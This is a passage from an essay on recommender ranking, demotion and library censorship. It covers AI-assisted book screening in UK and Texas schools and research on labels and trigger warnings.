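For *News Customization with AI* (2025), Chopra, Haaland and colleagues built a news app that let readers change how an article presented an event, for instance by making it simpler or less opinionated. In large field experiments, these options brought what people read closer to their stated preferences and made them more satisfied. Most readers wanted less opinion and more fact, and this preference persisted.

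*Shape Your Feed* (2026) describes a months-long test on a live platform with adult users in the United States and Canada. Users could steer the feed by tapping short replies that a language model had written to fit what was on the screen. These drew 76% of interactions, against 24% for fixed options with the same styling and exposure. On their own, the replies raised clicks on the interface by 3.3% but did not significantly improve the feed. Signs of bad experiences fell once the system also stored what people did not want and removed matching items before ranking. The stored profile could hold a remark like "no more Joe Hill for now".

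Another approach is to rank by values. Jahanbakhsh, Zhao and colleagues (2025), in *Value Alignment of Social Media Ranking Algorithms*, used the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's list of 19 basic values, which includes caring, achievement and pleasure. A language model labelled the values expressed in each post on a person's own X feed, and the system reordered the posts by how much weight that person gave each value. In two experiments, with 141 and 250 people, participants could tell the reordered feed from the original without labels, though less reliably when they had adjusted many values at once. The two orders were almost unrelated, with an average Kendall's tau of 0.06, where 1 means the same order, 0 means no relation and −1 means the reverse. The experiments tested whether people could recognise their values in a feed, which is easier to show than whether the feed made them better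 off.

*The Prosocial Ranking Challenge* (Stray, Baker and colleagues, 2026), the largest experiment, aimed at the good of society. It followed 9,386 people who used Facebook, X and Reddit on a computer around the 2024 American presidential election. For six months, a browser extension either changed their feeds according to one of five new rankings or left them alone. Some of the rankings promoted posts that showed compassion or reasoning, and another inserted news from reliable outlets. On average, the five rankings reduced hostility between political sides by 0.027 standard deviations, or about 1.5 points on a 100-point scale of feeling.

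Time spent fell by only 0.37 minutes a day on Facebook and 0.2 on Reddit, and it rose by 0.32 on X. Such small changes undercut the claim that any departure from engagement ranking must be ruinous. Users reported slightly worse experiences (by 0.038 standard deviations), and the study found no effect on their wellbeing. Stray and colleagues suspect that the inserted posts displaced content people valued. They also could not alter feeds on phones, where people do most of their scrolling, so a full rollout might have larger effects of both kinds.

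Northwestern University (2026) reports a similar balance in a two-month experiment on Bluesky. Limiting the influence of a small number of extreme users reduced the toxic content people saw, while their enjoyment stayed about the same. The effects on individual engagement were modest.

These studies provide fair evidence that recommenders can serve users' stated wishes better with acceptable drawbacks, particularly if they ask follow-up questions. The evidence that they can improve wellbeing is much weaker. The largest trial measured wellbeing and found no effect, but its rankings were chosen mainly to reduce political hostility. A ranking aimed at sleep or low mood might do better.

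### When the recommender changes the reader

A recommendation system helps to form the preferences it tries to measure, which the discussion so far has treated as fixed. Milli and colleagues admit that this affects even their comparison feed, because people tend to follow accounts that the algorithm has already shown them. After a few years, the algorithm has partly determined which accounts a person has chosen to follow.

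Feeds can also change opinions. *The political effects of X's feed algorithm* (Gauthier, Hodler and colleagues, 2026) reports an experiment that randomly assigned active American users to either the algorithmic feed or a chronological one for seven weeks in 2023. Switching from the chronological feed to the algorithmic one increased engagement and made people's political opinions more conservative. Earlier experiments that switched off the algorithm on Meta's platforms found no political effect, so not every feed changes opinions this way.

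A recommender influences the behaviour it learns from. *Unintended Consequences of Recommender System Interventions* (2026) studies a temporary campaign that a platform ran for the public good. People engaged with the campaign's content, and the recommender learned from that behaviour and rearranged their feeds. Engagement stayed higher after the campaign ended, which nobody had intended. According to the paper, a platform could also use this effect deliberately to discover interests that people have had no chance to show.

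A recommender can also misread an interest and then feed the misreading. In an earlier field experiment, Solheim and Wang (2026), in *Algorithms and Parasitic Content on Social Media*, found that algorithms suggested more weight-loss content to users who showed an interest in body positivity. Both subjects are about bodies, and presumably many people look at both. For someone trying to stop thinking about their weight they are close to opposites, and each accidental click makes the mistake look more like a preference. (What repeated exposure then does to people is a separate matter.)

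This makes it harder to test a recommender. *LLM-Assisted Reranking to Operationalize Nuanced Objectives in Recommender Systems* (2026) takes the first ten YouTube videos in a person's session and uses the eleventh video they watched as the reference. But YouTube's own suggestions probably influenced that eleventh choice. The test therefore credits the existing system for its own influence and gives a rival no credit for suggesting a video the person would have preferred but never saw.

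A harder problem is that recommendations can change what a reader prefers. Imagine a reader who likes poetry and crime fiction equally. By chance the system shows more crime fiction in the first week, the reader clicks on some of it, and so the system shows even more. After a year the reader hardly touches poetry and sincerely says that crime fiction is their favourite. Every recommendation matched their preferences at the time. Asking for their considered judgement would not reveal a problem, since they endorse what they now read.

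When a reader's tastes change, it is hard to say whether the system should have served the old ones or the new ones. Holding the reader to last year's tastes would be absurd, because people are allowed to change. But accepting whatever they now like would let a system succeed by making people easier to please. Ordinary training on past data does not encourage this, but training that rewards engagement over months could, because readers with narrow, predictable tastes are easier to keep. A reasonable test is whether the reader would still endorse the change after learning how it came about, although no current feed is known to apply such a test.

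Machidon (2025), in *Beyond Algorethics*, takes this worry further, arguing that recommenders reduce a person to a profile of past behaviour and so limit their growth. The paper offers no data of its own for this argument, which seems too strong as a general claim. Librarians also change readers' tastes, through Hollands's "small stretches", though a reader can notice and refuse that influence more easily than a recommender's.

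### Values in Goodreads reviews

Only one of these studies of values concerns books. In the Delft University of Technology master's thesis *On the Same Page?*, Doting (2026) asked whether ordinary book recommenders already reflect their readers' values. Doting used about 1.4 million English reviews by 17,673 users of the book review site Goodreads.

Doting measured values by counting words. A published dictionary assigns 1,080 English words to ten values, such as security, tradition, benevolence and power, from an older version of Schwartz's scheme. Doting counted these words in everything a user had written to rank the ten values for that user. It then did the same with the blurbs of the recommended books to get a ranking for the list, and used Kendall's tau to measure how well the two rankings agreed.

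The average agreement across four standard methods was 0.24. Ten values make 45 pairs, so roughly 28 pairs came in the same order in both rankings, compared with the 22 or 23 expected by chance. Doting calls this weak but positive alignment.

Even that may be an overestimate. One method, a form of matrix factorization, at first drew all its recommendations from 6% of the books, with a few titles dominating, and scored 0.269. A method that used 58% of the books scored the same. If offering nearly everyone the same bestsellers matches readers' values just as well, much of the agreement probably comes from words that are common in reviews and blurbs.

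Doting then gave each method the users' value profiles as extra information. The table shows agreement before and after. It also shows accuracy, a score from 0 to 1 for how high in the top ten a system placed books that the user later rated four or five stars.

| Method | Agreement before | Agreement after | Accuracy before | Accuracy after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Similar users | 0.269 | 0.327 | 0.0177 | 0.0096 |
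| Matrix factorization, equal training | 0.336 | 0.352 | 0.0105 | 0.0104 |
| Neural network using context | 0.133 | 0.128 | 0.0036 | 0.0020 |
| Model of reading order | 0.289 | 0.327 | 0.0250 | 0.0175 |

Agreement improved in three of the four methods, and accuracy fell noticeably in three. Matrix factorization first seemed to gain 31% in agreement, but the version with value profiles had also trained for longer. With equal training the gain shrank to 5%, and longer training alone improved agreement more than the value profiles did.

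Accuracy here means finding books that readers rated highly, so the loss goes beyond clicks. The similar-users method became almost half as good at finding books people liked, and the books it recommended were on average nearly twice as popular as before. The cause is probably a crude measure of values, though people's values may actually conflict with their ratings. Word counts ignore context, so a reviewer who complains about a villain's lust for power is counted as valuing power. Doting also found that the profiles were unstable from year to year until the sample was limited to people who wrote at least four reviews a year. Nobody asked the readers what they valued, or whether the new lists were any better. The thesis shows that values are technically easy to add to a book recommender but hard to measure well enough to be worth adding.

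### What libraries want from a recommender

Public libraries could in principle choose a recommender's target without worrying about advertising. In *Diversity of What?*, Vrijenhoek, Daniil and colleagues (2024) interviewed twelve people at three Dutch public organisations that had recommenders or were considering them. Four worked at a library that collects every book published in or about the Netherlands and coordinates 138 public libraries, a description that fits the National Library. Its app had a recommender, but staff were unhappy with it because people could not find books that might interest them.

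The library wanted to get more people reading, to get people to read more, and to correct historical biases in its collection, where one interviewee saw a great many white American men among the authors. *Ethical Recommenders in the Public Library Sector* (Daniil, 2022) had earlier described this research with the National Library, which focused on whether a recommender in the loan system would serve the library's social purpose. Inclusion conflicts with privacy, however, because a system would need to know or guess readers' ethnicity or sexuality to help them recognise themselves in a book's characters.

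Staff disagreed about taste, much as librarians have for a century. Some would be content if a patron read only comics and manga, and others wanted the system to push people towards more highbrow books. A human advisor can decide this privately for each reader, but somebody building a recommender has to build one answer into it or let readers choose.

The French National Library is planning personalised recommendations for Gallica, its digital library, especially for researchers. *For an ethics of personalized recommendation at the French National Library* names trust, transparency and the avoidance of filter bubbles (feeds that only repeat a person's existing interests) as the main ethical concerns. It also says the project forces the library to define the librarian's role.

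The Dutch public broadcaster in the same interviews has come closer to a working alternative. Its platform balances a viewer's predicted interest against a "public value score", based on a daily survey in which people rate programmes they have recently watched, for instance on whether they included several perspectives. A library could run a similar survey asking borrowers whether they were glad they had read a book. Without one, "people read more" is likely to be measured by counting loans, which is an engagement measure and would favour book A.

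## Selection, censorship and demotion in a ranking

A recommender shows a reader a few books and leaves thousands out of sight, whatever its target. Libraries do this too, and librarians have argued for most of a century about when leaving a book out is ordinary professional work and when it is censorship.

### What the codes require

Under the Library Bill of Rights, which the American Library Association (ALA) adopted in 1939 and has amended several times, libraries should provide material on all sides of an issue. They should not exclude a book because of who wrote it, or remove one because of "partisan or doctrinal disapproval". They also should not limit anyone's use of the library because of age, a rule that is contentious in schools.

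The ALA and a group of American publishers issued the Freedom to Read statement in 1953, during the McCarthy era. They defended making the widest range of views available, including views that most people think dangerous, and rejected attempts to confine adults to reading considered fit for adolescents. They accepted that ideas can be dangerous but argued that suppressing them harms a democracy more.

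ALA's Code of Ethics commits librarians to resist censorship and to keep their personal beliefs from interfering with access. In 2021 ALA added a principle on racial and social justice, which commits them to work against bias and promote diversity and inclusion. Lawrence had proposed a similar addition for readers' advisory. Both additions give librarians a reason to favour some books, while the older principles make them wary of favouring any.

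The International Federation of Library Associations and Institutions (IFLA) adopted a code for librarians worldwide in 2012. Librarians who follow it reject censorship by governments, religious bodies or civil groups. They accept the protection of minors as long as it does not reduce what adults can access. They also publish their policies for choosing and organising material, which few companies do for their rankings.

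These codes are not legally binding. They deal mostly with what a library holds and who may use it, and much less with the order in which people come across books. The entry on restricted access in ALA's policy manual (2026) probably comes closest to addressing that order. ALA objects to libraries keeping books they own in a locked case or behind a desk, much as Los Angeles once kept its novels behind a rail. The equivalent in a recommender is demotion, which means moving an item down a ranking so that fewer people see it, without removing it.

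### Asheim's distinction

No library can hold everything, so a rule against excluding books needs an account of which exclusions it forbids. Lester Asheim, who taught librarianship at the University of Chicago, gave the best-known one in a 1953 article, "Not Censorship but Selection".

Asheim argued that a selector and a censor may reject the same novel but approach the decision differently. The selector looks for reasons to keep a book, judges it as a whole, lets its strengths outweigh minor faults, and trusts readers to judge for themselves. The censor looks for reasons to reject it, and will do so over a single objectionable passage or something outside the book, such as the author's politics.

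Much of the difference between selection and censorship lies in the librarian's motive, and a missing book looks the same either way. A librarian who dislikes a novel can nearly always find a respectable reason not to buy it, such as weak reviews, low demand or a tight budget. Marjorie Fiske, a sociologist who interviewed California librarians in the late 1950s, found that many avoided books they expected to be controversial. Even an honest librarian may misjudge their own motives and not know whether they are selecting or censoring. And because every library leaves out most of what publishers produce, a sceptic can say that librarians accuse parents of censorship for wanting to exclude a book, when librarians do the same thing and call it selection.

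The sceptic is right that motive alone is a poor test, but an outsider can check some of Asheim's other criteria without knowing anyone's motives. These include whether somebody considered the whole book and whether they looked for its merits as well as its faults. Both criteria also make sense for a ranking.

### From rank 2 to rank 40

Suppose the bereaved reader's search for an unsparing novel about suicide returns 60 titles. The best match scores 0.92, and each title after it scores 0.01 less than the one before. A truthful, painful novel comes second with 0.91. The designer, worried about distressed readers, now subtracts a penalty for risk:

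$$\text{final}(u,i)=\text{score}(u,i)-\lambda\cdot\text{risk}(i)$$

Here $\text{risk}(i)$ is an estimate from 0 to 1 of how distressing book $i$ is, and $\lambda$ sets how much that estimate lowers the book's score. If the novel's risk is 0.77 and $\lambda$ is 0.5, its score falls to 0.525. If the other titles carry no penalty, 39 of them now score higher, and the novel drops to rank 40.

To estimate what the novel loses, researchers often assume that attention falls off with the logarithm of rank $r$:

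$$\text{exposure}(r)=\frac{1}{\log_2(r+1)}$$

The formula gives the top title an exposure of 1. If every reader looks at that title, about 63 in 100 look at the second and 19 in 100 at the fortieth. Real readers may stop much sooner, especially on a phone, but the formula is good enough for comparing designs.

| Rank | Exposure on a long scrolling page | Exposure when the page shows ten titles |
|---|---|---|
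| 2 | 0.63 | 0.63 |
| 8 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 12 | 0.27 | 0 |
| 40 | 0.19 | 0 |

The novel keeps about 30% of its exposure on the long page but none on the short one, where the effect for this reader is the same as deleting it. The length of the list can matter more than the size of the penalty. A book that slips from rank 8 to rank 12 loses about a seventh of its exposure on the long page and all of it on the short one. The tool on LibraNoir displays at most eight books, and an assistant answering in a sentence or two may name three. A company that sets a mild penalty for a scrolling page and reuses it in a chatbot could therefore end up removing books from the chatbot's answers without anyone deciding to.

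Some title has to rank fortieth, so a low rank doesn't prove censorship, any more than a book's absence from a collection does. A digital catalogue can hold another novel at almost no cost, but places near the top of a list are as scarce as shelf space. Promoting one book also demotes others, so a library that raises neglected authors in its rankings, as ALA's 2021 principle might encourage, lowers other authors a little. A rule that values must never affect the order would also forbid raising neglected authors.

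A better test of a demotion is whether it serves the reader's request. If someone wants a comforting book for the week after a funeral, placing a harrowing novel about suicide at rank 40 is selection, and a decent relevance score would put it there without any penalty. The bereaved reader instead asked for a book that "doesn't look away", so the risk score is probably responding to the features that make the novel a good match. Demoting it then overrules the request for the reader's own good, which is paternalism. That might sometimes be justified, but the designer should not describe it as picking the most suitable books.

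The designer also has to decide whether to tell readers when the ranking demotes a book. An advisor who holds back a title can say, "There's another one, but it's very graphic," but a ranked list gives no sign that anything is missing. If a book fits the request, a penalty puts it out of sight, and the reader has no way to discover or undo this, it is fair to call this concealed removal. This is true even if the book can still be found by name in the catalogue, because someone who asks for a recommendation usually doesn't know the name.

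A ranking can be easier to audit than a librarian's decision. An engineer can set $\lambda$ to zero and see which books move, but nobody can rerun a librarian's decision without the dislike that may have influenced it. This test does not show why the company wanted the penalty, which could be concern for readers or fear of bad press. It also works only if the caution is in a separate term. If a language model has learned during training to generally avoid suggesting dark books, there is no term to set to zero, so an auditor has to compare its answers to many similar requests.

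Asheim's criteria also distinguish between kinds of penalty. A score that counts violent scenes is based on parts of a book, and could easily be the same for a truthful novel and a lurid one. But subtracting that score from a book's ranking score still allows a very good match to outweigh the risk, while a filter that blocks any book with a flagged passage does not. Schools have recently tried something close to such a filter.

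### AI-written reasons in Salford

According to Index on Censorship's *School book banning escalates in the UK* (2026), the trouble at a school in Greater Manchester began with Laura Bates's *Men Who Hate Women*, a study of misogynist networks. The librarian, whom the magazine calls Emily, had ordered the book after staff training on the subject. She kept it in a section for the oldest pupils, and none of them had borrowed it. The headteacher saw it on a list of recommended reading and demanded its removal, so Emily moved it to the staff library.

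The school then opened an investigation. In November 2025 Emily arrived at work to find gaps on the shelves, and was told to go through the rest of the collection and remove books that were not written for children, might upset them, or might be "inappropriate", a word nobody defined. The school later produced a list of 193 entries, many of them single volumes of manga. The list included *Twilight*, Michelle Obama's *Becoming* and a graphic novel of *Nineteen Eighty-Four*.

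Each entry came with a reason. The school acknowledged in an internal document that AI had written these categorisations, but judged them "broadly accurate". Some are hard to read as objections, such as the reason given for Nicholas Sparks's *The Notebook*, "romantic drama about enduring love and memory loss". Terry Pratchett's *Soul Music* got a generic warning that it "may include" sexual material, violence and abuse. The School Libraries Group, part of Britain's professional body for librarians, says the book contains none of these.

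The school reported Emily to the local authority as a safeguarding risk, and Emily resigned. In January 2026 the authority upheld the complaint, finding that Emily had done no direct harm but had failed to follow safeguarding procedures. The chair of the School Libraries Group said this would keep Emily from ever working in a school again.

The Mill's *Revealed* then identified the school as the Lowry Academy in Salford, which rejected the librarian's account. The school said that it had not banned any books, but had carried out an audit, sorted the books into age-appropriate categories and returned them to the shelves, apart from "a very small number" that were unsuitable even for older children. Index on Censorship's *Greater Manchester school library censorship* (2026) contrasts this with an email in which the school sent Emily a list of books that the safeguarding lead "has removed from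 the library" and considered unsuitable to remain there. The two accounts are partly compatible. The books did leave the shelves, and some have since come back, but nobody outside the school seems to know how many.

The AI's part was probably smaller than some of the coverage implies. The Mill writes that AI also generated the three criteria for the audit, but its reporter had not spoken to the librarian, and Index on Censorship attributes only the categorisations to AI. This evidence suggests that staff chose the books and a language model supplied the reasons for removing them. That fits Asheim's description of the censor, who looks for reasons to reject a book. The model made this very easy, since it can generate possible objections to any book in a few seconds. The school conceded in one of its reports that it had removed several books because of "assumptions about potential themes".

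Emily had also restricted books. She had bought *The Crow*, a graphic novel whose plot centres on a rape and murder, after talking to 15- and 16-year-olds who wanted to read it. She kept it near her desk, away from younger pupils, and warned borrowers about its content. She and the school both thought some books were wrong for some children, but only she had matched particular books to particular readers.

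### Screening in Texas

Texas Senate Bill 13, which took effect in September 2025, gave school boards the power to approve and remove library books, a power librarians had largely held. It also requires schools to remove "indecent", "profane" or otherwise harmful material. K-12 Dive reports that the New Braunfels district closed its middle and high school libraries that October to review more than 195,000 books and other items, then reopened the libraries after a public outcry. According to district records, the district has put or will put over 3,000 books through AI review. By the time of the report, about 1,500 books, including three by Jane Austen, had been removed, restricted or moved to older pupils.

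PEN America's *1500 books banned in Texas* counts all of these as bans. SafeLibraries (2026), a campaigner's blog that supports the law, objects that the district just moved more than 800 of them from middle schools to high schools. This is a fair objection to the word "banned", since a 15-year-old can still borrow those books. But PEN America's figures also include more than 600 books at the high schools, and the district has no schools for older students to move those to.

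Many districts use software that flags books without analyzing their content. Bookmarked, a company that works with at least 150 Texas districts, told K-12 Dive that its product flags titles that have attracted bad publicity or appear on lists of banned books, including lists that PEN America publishes to protest bans. When a district removes a flagged book, the book may end up on another list, which makes the next district more likely to remove it. This resembles the feedback loop in a feed that learns from clicks it caused, except that this loop removes books. The company's chief executive said he shared this concern and planned a version that would flag books by content.

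Chatbots do at least address what is in a book, though not always correctly. *An Iowa District Used AI to Figure Out Which Books to Ban* (Pendharkar, 2023) reports that in 2023 a school administrator in Iowa asked ChatGPT which of about 50 often-banned books depicted sex acts, and the district removed 19. The Brennan Center for Justice, which opposes the practice, found that ChatGPT had wrongly identified three. Newer models would probably do better on such a question of fact, but whether a book is "indecent" or "profane" depends on whose standards apply.

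Texas librarians have objected to schools using AI to screen library books, though Rachael Welsh, who speaks for the state's school librarians on legislation, concedes that librarians can't read every title either (Price, 2025, *Texas Schools Are Using AI to Screen Library Books*). They rely on at least two professional reviews for each book. Their case against AI therefore has to be that a reviewer read the whole book and considered whether it was good, not that the librarians read it themselves.

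### Who wrote the list of 2,266 books?

In August 2026 Texas's lieutenant governor, Dan Patrick, accused school boards of ignoring the new law. *Lt. Gov. Dan Patrick proposes penalties for schools that keep "vulgar" books* (Serrano, 2026) reports that Patrick proposed lowering a school's rating by a full letter grade if inspectors found a single forbidden book. He offered a list from Recover America, a Christian conservative group, as a guide. The Texas Tribune counts nearly 2,200 titles on the list, and others have counted 2,266. The list includes *Lolita*, which librarians say no school would stock, but also *Hatchet*, a wilderness adventure that Texas schools have taught for years, and *Night*, Elie Wiesel's memoir of the Holocaust.

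Stroshane (2026), in *Debunking the Use of AI to Censor Library Collections* on ALA's intellectual freedom blog, calls this list "primarily AI-generated" but does not show how it was made. The Tribune's September report attributes the list to Recover America and does not mention AI. The campaign group EveryLibrary gives the most specific account in its *Statement on Texas Lt. Gov. Dan Patrick's "War on Books"*, which says the list was compiled from book-rating sites, records of earlier challenges and prison restrictions, with some of it apparently based on AI ratings. Bonnie Wallace, who promotes the list for Recover America, was already collecting titles before this. *Books Banned in Prisons, but Allowed in Schools?* (Wermus, 2025) describes how Wallace found dozens of "bad books" at her local high school. AI ratings probably contributed to the list, but there is no good public evidence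 that AI produced most of it.

Stroshane's main argument, which does not depend on this, is that a chatbot's answer follows the values in the question, so a district that asks about a book's vulgarity will hear about its vulgarity. He took books from the list and asked ChatGPT to summarise each one's educational merits instead. It readily supplied some for *Crank*, Ellen Hopkins's novel in verse about addiction, and for a sex-education comic that Patrick had singled out. Stroshane considers this a "one-for-one rebuttal" of the claim that the books don't belong in schools.

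Stroshane's prompt works much better as a demonstration than as a rebuttal. If a chatbot will find faults in any book when asked for faults, and merits when asked for merits, neither answer is much evidence about the book. Stroshane has in effect automated both Asheim's selector and his censor, and the prompt determines which one the chatbot imitates. Stroshane also says his prompt rests on an objective legal standard, citing the Supreme Court's 1982 decision in *Island Trees v. Pico*. But no opinion in that case won a majority, and in 2025 the federal appeals court that covers Texas held that library patrons cannot use a right to receive information to challenge removals.

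His practical advice is sounder. If AI finds no educational value in a book, he wants a committee of teachers and librarians to decide with the full text in hand, and to err on the side of access. A bill introduced in the Texas Legislature (2025) proposes a different safeguard, requiring a state agency to audit at least 5% of the books that companies had rated with AI, four times a year. These audits can catch errors in a model's account of what happens in a book, but they can't settle whether the book should stay.

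EveryLibrary Action's *LT Gov Dan Patrick Just Lost in Texas, Let's Win In D.C.* announced in September that Patrick had backed away from the list, but the list continued to have effects. According to Anderson (2026), in *Texas Book Ban*, the Dallas district told its schools to box up the listed titles and send them away for review. Burt (2026), in *As activists, lawmakers call on public schools to remove books from libraries*, reports that Lubbock's trustees instead stood by their own parent-led review. Yet Lubbock had ordered no library books between August 2025 and February 2026, while it put the new law into effect. Like a book ranked 40th in a list of recommendations, a book that nobody orders can go unseen without appearing on any list of banned books.

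### The case for removal

People who want these books out of schools usually don't accept that they are censors, and some of their arguments are good. They argue first that children have to attend school, and that a parent who would never allow a novel at home can't be there when a child borrows it. Lubbock's superintendent, while defending a book that campaigners wanted removed, described parental rights and transparency as the main theme of the law. Supporters also point out that most people accept some age limits. SafeLibraries presents the law as protection for children, and Wallace asks why schools should lend books that prisons prohibit.

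They also argue that school libraries should be accountable to the public, since taxpayers fund them and voters elect school boards but not librarians. Patrick denies that this amounts to banning, since anyone can still buy the books: "But we do not take taxpayer money and buy these books for our schools." According to beSpacific's *Texas schools are using AI to screen library books*, supporters in Pearland, where ChatGPT flagged 57 books as possible violations, value the technology for saving staff time.

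The argument that parents should decide what their children read supports letting them restrict their own children's borrowing, which Senate Bill 13 already does, but not removing a book. As Stroshane points out, removal also overrules the parents who would have allowed it. The argument that a book is unsuitable for younger readers supports moving it to an older group, as Lubbock did when it kept *Me and Earl and the Dying Girl*, a novel about a friend with cancer, only in its high schools. Neither argument applies to an adult like the bereaved reader.

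The accountability argument is the strongest of the three, and it applies more strongly to AI recommenders than to libraries. An elected board that removes a novel has to vote in public, and voters can replace its members, whereas a few engineers can demote the same novel for millions of people without announcing it. But the argument requires only that the people in charge make their choices openly and answer for them, not that they remove more books.

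Patrick points out that the books remain on sale, and a designer might likewise point out that demoted items remain in the catalogue. In both cases, the weakness is that availability helps only people who already know what they want and can pay for it.

### Auditing a ranking

ALA's *Guidance on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Libraries* says libraries should review AI search, ranking and recommendation features when they install them, after any major change, and on a regular schedule. They should look for patterns that reduce the visibility of particular topics, authors, viewpoints, languages or communities.

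Suppose three novels in the earlier search, at ranks 2, 5 and 9, all carry the same risk penalty. The penalty moves them to ranks 38, 42 and 47, which reduces their combined exposure from 1.32 to 0.55, or to zero if the page shows only ten titles. An auditor who repeats this comparison over a few thousand searches could report that novels about suicide have lost more than half their visibility, or all of it, even though the catalogue still lists every one. The auditor should also separate the searches by what people asked for, because a large loss would be a concern among people who had asked for these novels but not among people who wanted light reading.

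Libraries often can't rerun a ranking with the demotion penalty switched off, because they buy the software and the vendor controls the ranking. In that case, ALA advises them to record the limitation and examine whatever they can see, such as sample results and user complaints. These checks are much weaker than a rerun. The guidance also gives no threshold for how much lost visibility is too much.

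ALA also wants libraries to keep other routes to the same material that are predictable, explainable and not personalised, such as title search, subject browsing or a list in date order. It says patrons should be able to learn the reason for any automated decision that affects them. With subject browsing, the bereaved reader could open a heading for fiction about suicide and find the painful novel in its alphabetical place, regardless of how it was ranked. The library could still put gentler books first, and the reader could get past that decision without knowing that anyone had made it.

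A conversational assistant usually has no shelf to browse, so its designer would have to provide the second route another way. The assistant could offer all the matches in date order. Like the advisor, it could also tell the reader that it has left out two novels because they describe the death in detail, and offer the titles.

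## Labels, content warnings and age limits

Suppose an assistant tells the bereaved reader that it left out two novels because they describe the death in detail. It has described the novels, warned the reader about them and admitted to holding them back. In arguments about book labels, one side often defends one of these acts while the other side attacks a different one. A description conveys what a book is like. A content warning is a notice before a work that identifies potentially distressing content, so that the reader can prepare or choose something else. A restriction limits who may have the book.

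The same words can be used to describe a book, warn readers about it or restrict access to it. "Graphic suicide scene" is a description in a review and a warning on a cover. If a catalogue hides every book with that tag from people under 18, the tag is also a restriction.

### What librarians allow on a label

ALA has had a policy on labels since 1951. The current version, *Labeling and Rating Systems*, separates directional aids, which help people find a book, from prejudicial labels, which are meant to warn people about it, influence what they think of it or keep them away from it. Genre stickers, subject headings and call numbers are directional aids, and readers can ignore them. ALA calls the use of prejudicial labels a form of censorship. A directional aid can also become prejudicial if it makes a book harder to get, even when the librarian meant well.

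A "Horror" sticker is clearly acceptable because it helps both people who love horror and people who can't stand it, without revealing the library's opinion of the book. But ALA's *Labeling and Rating Systems Q&A* objects to marking Christian fiction with a cross, because this suggests that a public library prefers one religion. In a position statement, the American Association of School Librarians (AASL, 2021) also advises against labels based on identity.

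According to the ALA Q&A, adding "contains mild violence" to a graphic novel's catalogue record violates the Library Bill of Rights, because it assumes that everyone in the community objects to the same things. A "contains suicide" label would probably violate it too. But a catalogue record may carry a subject heading for fiction about suicide, which counts as neutral even though it reveals the same fact. The main difference is the word "contains", which makes the label read as a warning. NoveList's search term "gruesome" is blunter than either, and people use it to find books they want.

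ALA's objection is more persuasive when it concerns which facts a library chooses to label. If a library labels suicide and same-sex romance but not war or adultery, patrons can tell which subjects it disapproves of, even though every label is true. It is fairer to judge a factual label by whether the library applies it to every book with that feature, and whether it would help someone looking for the feature as much as someone avoiding it. "Contains suicide" can pass this test. Readers on BookTok, TikTok's book community, already use warnings both to avoid books and to find ones they want, as Al-Kaabi and Saltarski (2026) note in *Hur stor skada kan det göra att läsa en bok?*, a master's thesis at Lund University.

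"Not for under-16s" is somebody's judgement about readers and doesn't describe what is in the book. Librarians should leave such a rating in place if the publisher printed it on a DVD case, because ALA thinks removing it could be censorship. The Q&A, last updated in 2019, tells librarians not to copy ratings into the catalogue. The 2025 policy is slightly softer and requires libraries to name the source of any rating in the catalogue. Under both, a librarian may not use a rating to refuse a loan.

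An AI-written summary of a book's risks is harder to classify. The closest precedent is the book review, which ALA allows in catalogues if the library chooses reviews without favouring a viewpoint. But a reviewer considers the whole book, while a model asked only for risks will look for some, as the Salford school's list showed. The accuracy of such a summary is also limited. For *If there's a Trigger Warning, then where's the Trigger?* (2024), Wiegmann, Rakete and colleagues collected 4,135 English passages, each annotated with one of eight common warnings, and tested how well language models and other classifiers could label them. They concluded that automatic labelling was difficult but feasible, and that deciding whether a passage needs a warning is subjective. Newer models are probably more accurate, but greater accuracy can't resolve disagreements between reasonable readers.

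Such a summary is most useful when a reader can check it. "The narrator finds the body in chapter twelve, and the method takes up two pages" is either true or false, whereas "may include upsetting themes" fits most novels. ALA's rule about naming the source of a rating also makes sense here, so readers should know that a model wrote the summary and whether the summary was based on the book or on other people's reviews.

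### Do warnings reduce distress?

Since 2018, psychologists have run experiments on content warnings, which they often call trigger warnings. Bridgland, Jones and Bellet (2023) combined the results in *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*. They narrowed 407 search results to 12 studies, according to The Mental Elf's *Trigger warnings*. The meta-analysis included only warnings that told people the material might stir up memories or emotions from their past, which excluded age ratings such as PG-13. Most of the studies warned a random subset of participants, showed everyone something distressing, and measured their reactions immediately.

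The researchers looked at four outcomes. The effect sizes below come from the 2022 preprint, as summarised in Life in Mind's *A Meta-Analysis of the Efficacy of Trigger Warnings*. The number of studies for each outcome comes from the Association for Psychological Science's *Caution*, which reports on the published version.

| Outcome | Studies | Effect of a warning ($d$) | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
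| Distress after seeing the material | 9 | 0.02 | −0.05 to 0.10 |
| Distress while waiting for it | 5 | 0.43 | 0.09 to 0.77 |
| Avoiding the material | 5 | 0.06 | −0.09 to 0.21 |
| Understanding the material | 3 | 0.06 | −0.02 to 0.14 |

Here $d$ is the difference between the warned and unwarned groups in standard deviations. If the scores follow a bell curve, 0.43 means that about 67% of warned people felt worse while waiting than the average unwarned person. At 0.02 the figure is 51%, practically no difference. The published paper is less definite about avoidance. In it, Bridgland and colleagues write that warnings either made no difference to whether people looked or, in some circumstances, made them more likely to look.

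Most of the samples included trauma survivors, so these results can't be dismissed on the grounds that the participants had nothing to be warned about. A better objection is that the experiments, which tested adults mainly in Western countries, usually lasted a single session. Someone who takes a novel home reads it over days, and a warning might help them decide when to stop. The Mental Elf adds that some anxiety beforehand may be useful, since people preparing for something unpleasant would be expected to feel it.

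Later studies examined why so few people turn away. In *Curiosity Disturbed the Cat*, a 2022 paper on Instagram's warning screens, 80 to 85% of participants wanted to uncover a hidden image or chose to do so, and vulnerable people were no more likely than others to leave it covered. Flinders University's *Curiosity killed the trigger warning* (2025) describes a study in which 261 people aged 17 to 25 kept a diary for a week. Nearly 90% of those who saw a warning looked anyway, mostly out of curiosity. Participants with more symptoms of post-traumatic stress, anxiety or depression avoided the content no more than the rest. Victoria Bridgland, who led the study, suspects that vague warnings are partly to blame, because people who see only "TW" look to find out what the warning is about.

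The wording of a warning seems to matter. Setionago (2026), in *How the wording of a trigger warning changes our psychological response*, reports an experiment by Hannah Willems and colleagues, who showed 143 healthy adults a 12-minute film of violence and a fatal car accident. One group first read a detailed warning, another read only that the film might be distressing, and a third saw just an age restriction, with no warning. Anxiety was similar in all three groups. Over the next three days, the group given the vague warning had more unwanted memories of the film than the group given the detailed one. The group with no warning had no such increase, so the vague warning may have been worse than none. Participants in every group felt respected, even those who got no warning, so the experiment is weak evidence that warnings are a way of showing respect.

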